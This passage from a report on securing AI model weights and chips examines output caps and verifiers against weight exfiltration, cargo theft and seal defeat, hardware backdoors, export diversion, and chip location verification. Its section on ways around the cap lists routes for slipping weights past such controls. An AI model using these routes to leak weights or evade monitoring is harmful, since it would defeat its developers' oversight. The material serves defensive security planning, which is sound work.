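| Ten yes-or-no answers | About 0.08% | No | 1,280 |

In the last method, a small model drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it. The large model answers each question with one bit, and the small model uses the answers to revise its draft. The small model does not have to send the questions, because the protected side can run a copy of it and generate the same ones. The large model could then operate under a very low cap on outbound data while the small model writes everything the user sees.

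The abstract reports that ten bits recover 23 to 72 per cent of the gap between Anthropic's Haiku and Opus models on easier tests, and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. Haiku achieved much of that gain without any bits from Opus in a control experiment where it answered its own questions. On a set of school maths problems that Opus could solve and Haiku at first could not, Haiku got 19 per cent right by answering its own questions, compared with 23 per cent when Opus answered them. On a very hard general exam, the figures were 6.5 and 7.9 per cent. On competition maths, Haiku did better without Opus.

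Opus was also given the correct answer when it replied, which would not be available for a real customer's question, so the yes-or-no method is far from ready to replace normal answers. Prediction by a small model is more useful today because users get exactly the same text. But it requires both copies of the small model to make identical predictions, so the rounding differences that affect the verifier could also garble a message.

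Compression also makes stolen data harder to hide. Hidden data looks random, so an answer that carries it usually takes more bits to send and uses up the cap faster.

A small group of people produced much of this work. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both of Rinberg's papers and is acknowledged in the SL5 draft. The fact that all three documents consider egress limits promising is therefore weaker evidence than three independent endorsements would be.

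### Ways around the cap

A limit on outbound data does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. Greenblatt lists physical routes such as staff smuggling out storage devices and a small robot hidden in the building during construction. He still thought forcing attackers to use such methods would be a big win, because a hacker abroad cannot carry a drive out of the building.

Small models are much harder to protect this way. Greenblatt guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up 50 GB, and copying them out at 1 MB a second would take about 14 hours even without further compression. Research code and training methods, which Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect, are smaller still, so a cap designed for terabytes of weights would barely slow their theft.

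The cap also has to apply to the total data leaving through all exits. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server had its own limit of 1 MB a second, together they could send 1 TB in 100 seconds. A thief could also copy an encrypted backup from a poorly guarded storage service, and would then need to get only the tiny decryption key past the cap.

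A slow leak can also add up across many users. In the comments on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, one reader imagined a leak of 128 bytes, about two short sentences, in every user session. Leaking a 0.64 TB model this way would take about 46 years at 10 million sessions a month, but five and a half months at a billion sessions a month.

Finally, a rival may not need the weights. In distillation, someone sends a model many questions and trains another model to imitate the answers. The verifier would find nothing wrong because all the data leaves as genuine, normal output. Brown and colleagues note that the imitation is usually much worse than the original. Limiting how many questions each customer can ask is a more direct defence. An attacker who controls the servers could also use the model there without supervision. Greenblatt considered this much less harmful than stealing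 the weights, but still a serious problem.

### Are the cap and the verifier independent?

The two protections work well together when the thief hides the weights in answers. The cap limits how much data leaves, and the verifier limits how much of that data can be stolen weights. With a cap of 1 MB a second and the measured limit of 0.5 per cent, a thief could send only 5 kB of weights a second. Sending a 1 TB model compressed tenfold would take about 230 days, compared with 28 hours under the cap alone.

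The cap and the verifier also fail for different reasons. The cap relies on a piece of hardware and applies regardless of what the data means, while the verifier relies on statistics, so a flaw in either the hardware or the statistics does not affect the other defence. This is close to the forced diversity that Littlewood and Strigini recommend.

The logs and the cap are not fully independent. Both work only on the outbound connections the company knows about, so data can leave through a forgotten one without being logged or capped. If the same server writes the logs and enforces the cap, an attacker who takes it over can falsify the logs and raise the cap. An administrator who controls both could do the same.

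The verifier needs its own copy of the weights to rerun the answers, which gives thieves another place to steal them. Rinberg and colleagues suggest limiting the verifier's outbound data as well. That limit can be very low, because the verifier only has to report which answers look suspicious. No one who can change the main cap should also control this limit.

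## How are chips protected from theft and tampering during shipment?

Accelerators are shipped as freight, so limits on outbound data don't protect them in transit. Someone could steal a crate, swap its contents, or tamper with them and send the crate on. Even when the buyer and seller are honest, outsiders and the people who carry and store the goods can do any of these things.

### How much do thieves take?

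CargoNet, a business of the American data company Verisk, collects reports of cargo theft in the United States and Canada. It recorded 3,594 incidents in 2025, about as many as in 2024, but estimated losses rose 60 per cent to nearly $725 million, according to Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses Surge to Estimated $725 Million in 2025* (2026).

The losses then became more concentrated. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses More Than Double to $304 Million in Q2* (2026) counts 677 incidents in the second quarter of 2026, 26 per cent fewer than a year earlier, yet losses rose from $135.7 million to $304.6 million. A few thefts worth millions of dollars each caused much of the rise. Over the first nine months of the year, reported thefts fell 25 per cent while the average value of the stolen goods rose 72 per cent, according to Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026). Thieves seem to be choosing loads more selectively.

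Thieves' preferred targets include metals and business computer equipment. Verisk notes that a load of computer equipment can be worth several million dollars and still travel as ordinary dry freight, with ordinary security. IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* (2026) cites an NBC News figure of more than $100 million in data-centre equipment thefts since June 2026.

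These figures don't show how likely a particular shipment is to disappear, because they leave out the shipments that arrive safely. They also contain almost no information about tampering because, unlike a missing trailer, an alteration can go unnoticed and therefore unreported.

### Packing and sealing

Before a shipment leaves the factory, staff can record the serial number of every unit and pack the goods in plain boxes that don't reveal the contents. Although recording serial numbers doesn't prevent theft, it can help prove that a unit was stolen. After two pallets of Nvidia graphics cards disappeared from São Paulo's main airport, a serial number visible in an online advertisement linked one card to the missing shipment (Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California* describes the case).

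Staff then seal the crate and the trailer. Fleet.ie's *Cargo Theft* includes seals that meet ISO 17712, the international standard for mechanical seals on freight containers, among the measures used on high-security trailers. The standard grades seals mainly by how much force they withstand. A stronger seal slows down a thief in a hurry, but a spy who wants to alter the goods unnoticed may still be able to open it and close it again without leaving a trace.

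Roger Johnston and his colleagues ran that test for years at two US national laboratories, first Los Alamos and then Argonne. In *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, Johnston and Warner (2010) give results for 244 designs, from cheap mechanical seals to electronic ones. They counted a seal as defeated if one person could open and reseal it without anyone detecting it.

| Result for 244 seal designs | Average | Median |
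|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Extra cost of each further attack | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise a successful attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Over half of the seal designs were in use for critical purposes, and 19 per cent played a role in nuclear safeguards. More expensive seals gave hardly any more protection, since each extra dollar spent on a seal was associated with about a quarter of a second more work for the attacker.

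Earlier results from Los Alamos National Laboratory were similar, with defeat times ranging from three seconds to two hours and averaging four minutes. In *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) demonstrated 289 attacks on another batch of 198 seals and defeated every seal quickly with low-tech methods. The batches probably overlap with the later 244, so adding the totals would count some seals twice.

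The testers were also specialists who had time to study each seal, and someone working on a parked trailer at night might do worse. Some seals have presumably improved since 2010, but one that took several times longer than 43 seconds to defeat would still take only minutes.

How well a seal works also depends on the person who inspects it. At a security conference in 2006, Johnston's team asked 71 tamper-detection experts to examine packages, some of which a college student had opened using simple methods. The experts did no better than guessing. If data centre inspectors do no better, a second seal on the crate won't help them detect tampering.

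Johnston and Warner mainly recommend inexpensive training. Most of the attacks have simple countermeasures, but the people who fit and inspect seals need to know how a particular seal fails and to practise on examples. Johnston and colleagues had already found in 2002 that small changes to a seal or how it is used could help dramatically, but that users almost never made them.

Johnston and Warner also propose an "anti-evidence" seal, which holds a secret from the moment staff close it and erases the secret when somebody opens it. An ordinary seal stores evidence that somebody opened it, and an attacker can hide that evidence or fit a fresh seal. With an anti-evidence seal, the attacker has no evidence to hide and can't restore a secret they never knew. The parts for two of the prototypes cost about $6 and $15. Johnston and Warner say that problems with batteries, false alarms and control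 of the secrets remain unsolved, and that nobody was interested in better seals.

### Who collects the crate?

A truck whose operator was posing as a food transport company left Oakland for Texas on 29 August with six pallets of Nvidia hardware worth $11.4 million. Police received a report of the theft 15 days later, on 13 September, according to Tom's Hardware. A perfect seal would have made no difference, because the shipper's side had handed the goods to the impostor.

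This kind of theft has declined less than ordinary theft. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the incidents that Verisk classifies as theft fell from 488 to 378, while false pickups fell only from 165 to 158. The more sophisticated schemes usually start with a hacked business email account. Thieves can use it to see which shipments are valuable and to change shipment details while posing as a trusted company.

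A hacked account can defeat several layers of security at once. If warehouse staff check the driver's name and number plate against an email, the thief may have supplied the details in that email. The check is a separate layer only if it uses a source outside the account, such as a phone number that the shipper recorded before the booking.

In *Building the future of AI with AI hardware security*, Ryan (2026) recommends verifying the broker, carrier, driver, vehicle and location at every pickup, and never releasing goods based on a single email, call or credential. He was writing for Overhaul, which sells shipment monitoring, but shippers can follow this advice without buying anything from the company.

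Shippers can also require a certified carrier. The Transported Asset Protection Association (TAPA), whose members include manufacturers and freight companies, publishes a trucking standard with three levels of protection. According to DNV's *TAPA TSR Certification*, it covers drivers, vehicles, routes, monitoring and incident response. TAPA's *Trucking Security Requirements* (2023) makes extra rules on monitoring, locks, escorts and hacking optional. A shipper who asks only for "a TAPA carrier" may get none of these extras, so the contract has to name both the level and the extras required.

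To certify a fleet of more than 300 trucks under the 2023 rules, an auditor inspects 7 per cent of them, up to a maximum of 25. The auditor lists three times as many trucks as needed, and the carrier chooses which of them to present. This saves the carrier from taking busy trucks off the road, but it greatly weakens the audit. Suppose half the trucks in a fleet of 1,000 fall short of the standard. A random sample of 25 would almost certainly include some of them, but a list of 75 would contain about 37 trucks that meet the standard, and the carrier could present 25 of those.

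TAPA does not guarantee that its standards will prevent theft. According to *TAPA EMEA updates supply chain security standards* (Kühl, 2026), revised versions came into force on 15 September 2026, with the certification rules, including those on sampling, in a separate document.

Many loads reach the carrier through a broker, who arranges transport without owning trucks. TAPA's American branch published a standard for brokers, *2025 Freight Broker Security Requirements* (2025). When a certified carrier subcontracts a load, the trucking standard requires the contract to pass on the security rules. Thiergart and colleagues want security rules to extend to hardware suppliers in the same way, including subcontractors several steps removed from the laboratory.

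### Escorts, trackers and overnight stops

Thieves stole two loads of AI hardware travelling from Silicon Valley to Southern California, even though both had escorts. In each case, a car disabled the escort vehicle, and the truck drove on and disappeared. Investigators suspect the truck drivers. Both thefts involved carrier registrations that had recently changed hands, so the carrier's good record may have belonged to its previous owner.

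*Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) summarizes a WIRED investigation. It reports that WIRED could not confirm the thefts with five police agencies, but that two people in freight security corroborated them.

NBC News reported two similar thefts, of loads worth $13 million and $10 million. They may be the same cases, because both accounts quote the same private investigator and their routes differ only in the final destination. IBTimes UK reports that the $10 million load also had a tracker, whose coordinates somebody had apparently falsified. If the driver was part of the plan, he could undermine both the escort and the tracker, so they would not be independent layers. A second tracker, hidden in the cargo without the driver's knowledge, would be more independent than a second escort car.

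Johnston and Warner suggest that a monitoring device should regularly send an "all OK" message that only the owner can verify, instead of sounding an alarm when something goes wrong. Thieves can block an alarm, but if they block the regular message, its absence alerts the owner. The message would not reveal that the device had been deceived about where it was, so the owner needs another way to check the location. Johnston and Warner also note that a real-time alarm is pointless if nobody can respond immediately, so someone has to be able to reach the truck or get the police to it.

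Shipments also need protection while parked. In July 2025, a trailer holding about $15 million of goods, mostly AMD chips and Apple products, arrived after hours at a trucking company's yard in Reno, Nevada. The yard reportedly had no fence or guards. Thieves hitched the trailer to another truck and drove off, and nobody noticed until a manager arrived the next morning (HotHardware's *$15M Truckload Of Apple Products And AMD Chips Stolen In Brazen Heist* (2025)). The simplest remedy would have been to schedule the delivery for when staff were there.

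TAPA has separate standards for warehouses and truck parking. The parking standard covers sites in 17 European countries, according to STAT Times' *TAPA truck parking network grows 150% across Europe amid theft rise*. The new warehouse standard includes rules on network security, but DQS, a certification company, stresses that they are optional. That seems lenient because hacked accounts play a large part in the most costly thefts.

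Dishonest staff can enable theft even from a well-equipped warehouse. Brazilian police suspect three airport workers of the São Paulo theft, including one responsible for checking and releasing goods. Cameras recorded the pallets being removed but did not prevent the theft. If releasing the goods had required a second person from a different employer, the thieves would have had to recruit that person too.

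At each handover, the two sides should count the units, compare the seal numbers with the shipper's list and sign for what they find. Frequent checks also help people discover thefts sooner, which matters because few stolen goods are recovered. Scott Cornell of TAPA Americas estimates that six or seven in ten stolen shipments of all kinds end up overseas, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* (2026). A server that costs about $550,000 in the United States can sell for over $1.1 million in China, where export rules restrict supply.

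The owner can at least prevent someone who steals chips from also getting model weights. New machines should ship without the weights or any of the laboratory's keys, and receive them only after passing inspection.

### Comparing a machine with its factory record

NIST (2026) lists counterfeits, firmware alteration and re-marking (relabeling a chip as something it is not) among the threats to semiconductors. To detect a change, the buyer needs a trustworthy description of the machine as it left the factory.

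A platform certificate is one such description. It is a digital record, signed by the manufacturer, of the parts in a particular computer. NIST demonstrated its use in a practice guide, *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (2022), also known as SP 1800-34. In outline, the check works like this:

1. The factory lists the computer's main parts with their makers, models and serial numbers.
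2. The manufacturer signs the list and ties it to a security chip on the computer's main board, which holds a private key.
3. When the computer arrives, the buyer's software checks the signature and asks the security chip to prove that it holds the key.
4. The software reads the serial numbers of the parts now in the computer and compares them with the list.

Comparing serial numbers from before and after shipment should reveal whether someone replaced a drive or a network card on the way, if the new part reports its own number. But a forged part can report the number of the part it replaced, and an extra chip that reports nothing will not appear in the comparison. Legitimate repairs also cause mismatches, so the repairer has to supply a signed update. Without these updates, staff may get used to ignoring the warnings.

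Buyers and suppliers also need to describe parts in the same way. SecurityWeek reported that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has published a framework for consistently naming and describing the components in a hardware bill of materials, which is a list of a product's parts. Participants in a NIST workshop were still calling for common terminology and for traceability throughout a chip's life, so buyers can't yet expect a full record with every accelerator.

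A cryptographic key unique to each accelerator is stronger proof of identity than a serial number, because a substitute can't sign the buyer's challenge without that key. Attestation can also reveal changed firmware, but it can't detect an extra component on the board that doesn't alter the firmware, or a change to the circuits that produce the attestation.

Images can reveal some tampering that electronic checks miss. The factory photographs or X-rays each board, and the buyer takes the same images on arrival. Comparing a board with its own earlier image works better than comparing it with a standard one, because harmless differences between boards aren't mistaken for tampering. An added component might be obvious, but a few changed transistors would be hard to spot among the about 208 billion sealed inside a Blackwell accelerator's package.

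### How Apple checks its servers

Apple combines several of these checks for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), the company inventories each server's components at the factory and takes high-resolution images of them. It then seals the server and activates a switch that detects if the server is opened.

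At the data centre, Apple inspects the server again before putting it into service. Several teams compare data from independent sources, and an observer from outside the company monitors the work. Apple issues a certificate for the keys rooted in that server's chip only after this inspection. A customer's device will not send data to a server that lacks a valid certificate.

The process depends on people as well as hardware. A dishonest employee would have to deceive other teams and the observer to get an altered server into service. The check is fail-closed, meaning that a server that misses the inspection has no certificate and receives no customer data.

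A frontier laboratory would find Apple's approach hard to copy in full, because Apple designs the chip, the server and the customer's device, while a laboratory usually buys accelerators from one company and servers from another. The laboratory would need both suppliers to share factory records and images. Apple's account is evidence that the checks are practical, but not that they catch a skilled attacker, because it omits how many servers failed the inspection and whether anyone tried to get altered ones past it.

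### Which layer covers which loss?

No row of this table covers all three losses well.

| Layer | Theft of the shipment | Substituted parts | Hidden modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain packaging | Makes valuable loads harder to pick out | Makes targeting harder | Makes targeting harder |
| Vetted carrier and pickup checks | Strong if thieves can't alter the booking details | Keep some dishonest people away | Keep some dishonest people away |
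| Seal | None | May show that someone opened the crate | May show that someone opened the crate |
| Tracker | Can help find the goods if someone responds quickly | None | None |
| Escort | Delays thieves | Little if the driver is dishonest | Little if the driver is dishonest |
| Count of serial numbers | Shows what is missing | Finds careless swaps | None |
| Platform certificate | None | Finds many swaps | Misses parts that report nothing |
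| Images from factory and arrival | None | Find visible differences | Find added components, but not changes inside a chip |
| Device identity and attestation | None | Strong for chips with their own keys | Finds changed firmware, but not changed circuits |

A tracker can report a server's correct position for the whole journey even if someone has altered the server. It might show an unplanned stop, which would be a good reason to inspect the server closely, but the inspection would have to find the change. Attestation doesn't reveal theft, because a stolen accelerator is still genuine and can pass, which might reassure someone buying it from the thief.

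The only layers that help against changes to a chip's internal circuits are those that keep people away from the crate or show that someone opened it, and none of them examines the circuits themselves.

### Testing some of the delivery

Thiergart and colleagues ask laboratories to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The testers confirm that the host computer can't read the accelerator's memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware. Thiergart and colleagues also ask laboratories to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests.

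Sampling is good at finding a fault that every chip shares, such as a security feature that doesn't work as advertised. It is much worse at finding a few altered units. If a delivery contains N accelerators, of which k are altered, and the laboratory tests n at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered unit is roughly:

1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

For a delivery of 10,000, that gives:

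| Altered accelerators | Chance with 100 tested | Chance with 1,000 tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 64% | Over 99.9% |

Testing a sample reveals tampering only if an altered unit in it fails the test, and an accelerator with a dormant extra function might pass all three of the draft's tests. Looking inside the chip would be more thorough but usually destroys it. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of ten altered units, the laboratory would have to examine about 2,600 accelerators, or about $180 million of equipment at $550,000 for a server with eight of them.

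An attacker may not need many altered units. But if 64 accelerators share Kimi K3's 1.56 TB of weights evenly, each holds only about 24 GB, so an altered part elsewhere in the server could be more useful to a thief if the unencrypted weights pass through it.

The laboratory can also wait until after delivery to pick at random which accelerators will hold weights. If ten of the 10,000 accelerators are altered and the laboratory picks 64, there is about a 6 per cent chance that it picks at least one altered accelerator. Random selection costs almost nothing, but it helps less as the laboratory uses more of the delivery for sensitive work.

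### Changes made before the factory record

All comparisons on arrival work only if the machine was sound when the factory recorded it. If someone alters a board before the factory photographs it, the factory and arrival photos will match. If someone adds a hidden function to the chip's design, every chip will have it, so comparing a sample of chips with one another won't reveal it. A factory employee who can sign false records could also make an altered machine pass. Crypto AG's weakened machines would have passed too, because the weaknesses were part of the genuine product.

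Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other security mechanism. They want chip companies to use tamper protection during design, manufacturing and assembly, and to screen people who work on critical components. They also want laboratories to buy from qualified manufacturers. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme could help with some components, but private companies can use it only if they are contracting for the government.

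Thiergart and colleagues say less about verifying chips than about building the room that houses them. This is understandable, because a laboratory can inspect its own construction but has to rely on others for what happens in a chip factory.

The chip's designer can narrow the gap by cutting open a few finished chips and comparing them with the original design instead of the factory's record. This comparison could expose a change the foundry made, but not one already in the design. A second chip supplier, like a second freight company, adds a layer of security only if the laboratory uses the second supplier's hardware to check or contain the first's.

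Arrival checks also don't cover what happens later. Genuine, correctly signed firmware may contain an undiscovered flaw, and a technician may fit an altered part a year after delivery. Replacement parts therefore need the same checks as new machines, even when a repair is urgent.

If an altered accelerator reaches a weight enclave, the egress limit still slows theft of the weights, but it would not stop the accelerator from quietly corrupting the model.

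## What stops a buyer or shipper from diverting chips?

Seals and certified carriers protect a shipment when its owner wants it to arrive. They do little against diversion, because the buyer or the freight company is then the adversary.

The best-documented cases involve American rules on China. Since 2022, the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced accelerators, and servers containing them, to China and Hong Kong. A company there that cannot get a licence has to buy through someone who claims to want the chips elsewhere. Several layers test that claim:

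| Layer | When it applies | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Before the sale | The stated buyer, destination and use |
| Customer check | Before the sale | The buyer's records, such as leases |
| Freight documents | At shipment | Codes and descriptions from the customer or shipping staff |
| Hidden tracker | On the way | A device the smuggler has not found |
| On-site inspection | After delivery | What inspectors see at the buyer's site |
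| Location verification | After delivery, repeatedly | A key inside the chip and the speed of light |

### Three checks and one lie

Sellers apply to the US Commerce Department for export licences. In November 2026, the department announced that chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil would need a licence too, according to News' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026). The same rules require data centres with American chips to verify their customers more strictly, because Chinese companies have rented computing power abroad instead of importing chips.

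The seller's staff separately ask who will use the machines and whether the buyer has somewhere to run them. When the machines ship, the freight papers include a code showing whether export controls apply.

One lie can defeat all of these checks, even though different organisations carry them out. If a shell company in Malaysia claims to be the end user, that claim can appear in the licence application, the seller's files and the freight papers. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes the usual pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor imports the chips legally, somebody relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears.

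### Thousands of dummy servers

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker, Ting-Wei Sun. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be their end user. A logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

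Prosecutors don't say how much reached China in total, but they allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At about $550,000 for a server with eight accelerators, that is roughly 930 servers, or 7,400 accelerators. Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators to run Kimi K3, so that many could run more than 100 copies of the model.

The scheme allegedly survived several checks. Supermicro's compliance team became suspicious as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors say that the co-founder and the manager then took steps to lift the holds, and that the manager arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting the buyer had enough data-centre space for its purchases (Nonpro Archive, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026).

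For a company audit in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers. They used some of them again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing the replicas, using a hairdryer to move serial-number stickers. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but does not explain what first led investigators to the buyer.

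Sun later pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, as The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports. The co-founder denies the charges, and the manager has not appeared in court, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*. Supermicro said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it is not a defendant and that the alleged conduct broke its rules.

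If the allegations are true, the inspectors were checking the wrong thing, because dummy servers can carry genuine serial-number stickers. Inspectors would probably have exposed the dummies quickly by picking some machines at random, switching them on and requesting attestation. Even so, an August inspection would have been too late to recover the servers from April and May, which had left about three months earlier, though it could have stopped further sales.

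### A shipping code on 47 shipments

Freight companies may also help divert chips. US authorities are investigating Apex Logistics, a Singapore-based company owned by the shipping group Kuehne+Nagel, according to Business Standard's *US probes Singapore-based Apex Logistics over alleged Nvidia chip smuggling*. They suspect it may have helped move Supermicro servers with Nvidia chips from the United States to Southeast Asia. The servers would then have gone to Hong Kong and by road into mainland China.

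The investigation covers 47 shipments from 2024. A person familiar with Apex's response said that two employees had labelled each shipment with a code meaning that export controls did not apply. Both left shortly after Apex learned of the investigation. Apex says it is cooperating fully and describes the matter as "a small number of shipments" that may have gone on to prohibited places. The authorities had announced no charges against Apex when the report appeared.

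Nobody has said how many servers were involved. Prosecutors in other cases have identified shipments of 50 to 60 servers. If all 47 shipments were that size, they would total 2,350 to 2,820 servers, but some may have been much smaller. Apex reportedly cannot determine the number from its own records, because it relied on codes that its customers and the two employees had assigned. A false code could therefore get a shipment past the export check and leave the carrier without a reliable record of what it had carried.

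Public reports don't reveal how investigators found the 47 shipments. Investigators first contacted Apex in late 2024, after most of that year's shipments had presumably left.

In another case, Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said in November 2026 that Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia a year earlier, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. Gigabyte's statement establishes where the servers came from, but not who moved them or whether the Malaysian customer knew.

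### Trackers that the government hid

In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some chip shipments. The Nation Thailand, which carried the story as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), says they did this only for selected shipments under investigation. According to Fortune (2025), American law enforcement has used such trackers for decades, but only recently for chips, and the aim is to build cases against smugglers.

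Five people in the server trade knew of trackers in shipments from manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro. Reuters could not find out how often the authorities used them or when they started, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many smugglers the trackers have helped catch.

The American Bazaar reports that one shipment of Dell servers in 2024 had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden inside the packaging and the servers. The hidden trackers matter most if smugglers repack the goods, as they allegedly did in the Supermicro case, because a tracker on the original box is then left behind. But the trackers are not fully independent layers, because a smuggler who finds the large one has a good reason to look for the others.

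The tactic shows that the authorities did not rely on paperwork for shipments they considered risky. But it does little about a buyer or shipment that nobody suspected in advance. It could also confuse honest buyers, because a laboratory that finds an unexplained device inside a new server cannot easily tell whether an investigator or a spy put it there. The laboratory should probably reject the machine either way.

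### How quickly can the chip answer?

Location verification could cover every chip instead of a few suspicious crates. In the delay-based version, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs it with its own key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

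greatest distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond (ms). A reply after 10 ms therefore puts the chip within 1,500 km of the landmark. Light in an optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which gives a tighter estimate:

| Round trip | Limit at the full speed of light | Limit if the signal used only fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
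| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

The middle column is safer against a smuggler, because radio links can carry signals at almost the full speed of light.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip should be nearby. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 ms, and a reply within 10 ms shows that the chip is not there. The test is much harder close to the Chinese border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the border, so a landmark there would need a reply in about 1 ms to show that a chip had not crossed into China.

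Ordinary errors all make the chip seem farther away than it is, because cables take detours, busy routers delay messages, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 4 ms, even a chip in the same room can prove only that it is within 600 km. The operator can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, or use several landmarks and see where their circles overlap. One slow reply is poor evidence of smuggling, since a damaged cable could cause it.

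A distant chip can't reply quickly enough to seem nearby, because its signal can't travel faster than light. But somebody who copied the chip's key could have another machine near the landmark answer in its place, so the method depends on how well the chip resists tampering. An attacker could also take over the landmark and falsify its measurements.

A smuggler may disconnect the chip from the network, so location verification helps only if somebody keeps a list of chips that should respond and investigates those that don't. Some honest owners' chips won't respond either, because they are in isolated systems such as Venado. Those sites would need inspections or a landmark inside their own network.

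### Nvidia's software

Grunewald says companies have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that by December 2025, Nvidia had privately shown customers optional software that estimated a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence product has been generally available since May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that customers install on their servers. The program can read data about each accelerator but cannot change anything. On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, it also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine.

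Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software was unlikely to stop smuggling while it was optional, because operators could decline to use it. Nvidia has since begun requiring it from Southeast Asian cloud companies that want official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States.

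Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 accelerators. That is a modest number, since *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure as an example of what one frontier developer uses for training. Nvidia has set no public timetable and has not explained how it will establish location during government audits. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it has not disclosed any penalties either.

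Accounts differ on how much Nvidia can see. Jacobs writes that the company can tell when its chips appear in forbidden regions. Korea JoongAng Daily cites TechCrunch's finding that the software sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled stock by itself. If TechCrunch is right, the software mostly helps honest customers prove that they still have their chips. That proof would still be useful, because a buyer with a warehouse full of dummies could not produce it.

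### Would the Chip Security Act make tracking compulsory?

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee passed it in March 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

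On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put the bill in the annual defence package, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has done every year for half a century, before the bill could become law.

The Commerce Department could implement the Act with either a strong check or a fairly weak one, depending on whether it chooses tracking or inventory monitoring. In tracking, a landmark's measurement relies on physics and the chip's key, while an inventory system might accept whatever the customer's software reports.

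### Objections from customers, companies and China

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. The H100 demonstration and Nvidia's new requirement have weakened that argument, but neither shows how well tracking works against a smuggler trying to defeat it.

Privacy depends on what the software collects. A landmark needs only a signed reply and a time, which reveal roughly where a chip is but nothing about its workload. Fleet Intelligence also records power use, how busy each accelerator is and how much data moves between machines. A competitor or government could use these records to learn something about a customer's business. O'Gara and colleagues want limits on who can see such information and how they may use it.

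Any tracking program also gives attackers a new target. Nvidia says that customers can inspect its code and that the software cannot switch a chip off. This protects honest customers, but it also prevents Nvidia from disabling a chip it knows was smuggled. A remote off switch would hurt smugglers more, but an attacker who gained control of it could shut down data centres that had broken no rules.

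A further problem for a weight enclave is that the reply has to leave the building through a channel that could also leak an encryption key, so its owner may reasonably prefer an on-site inspector.

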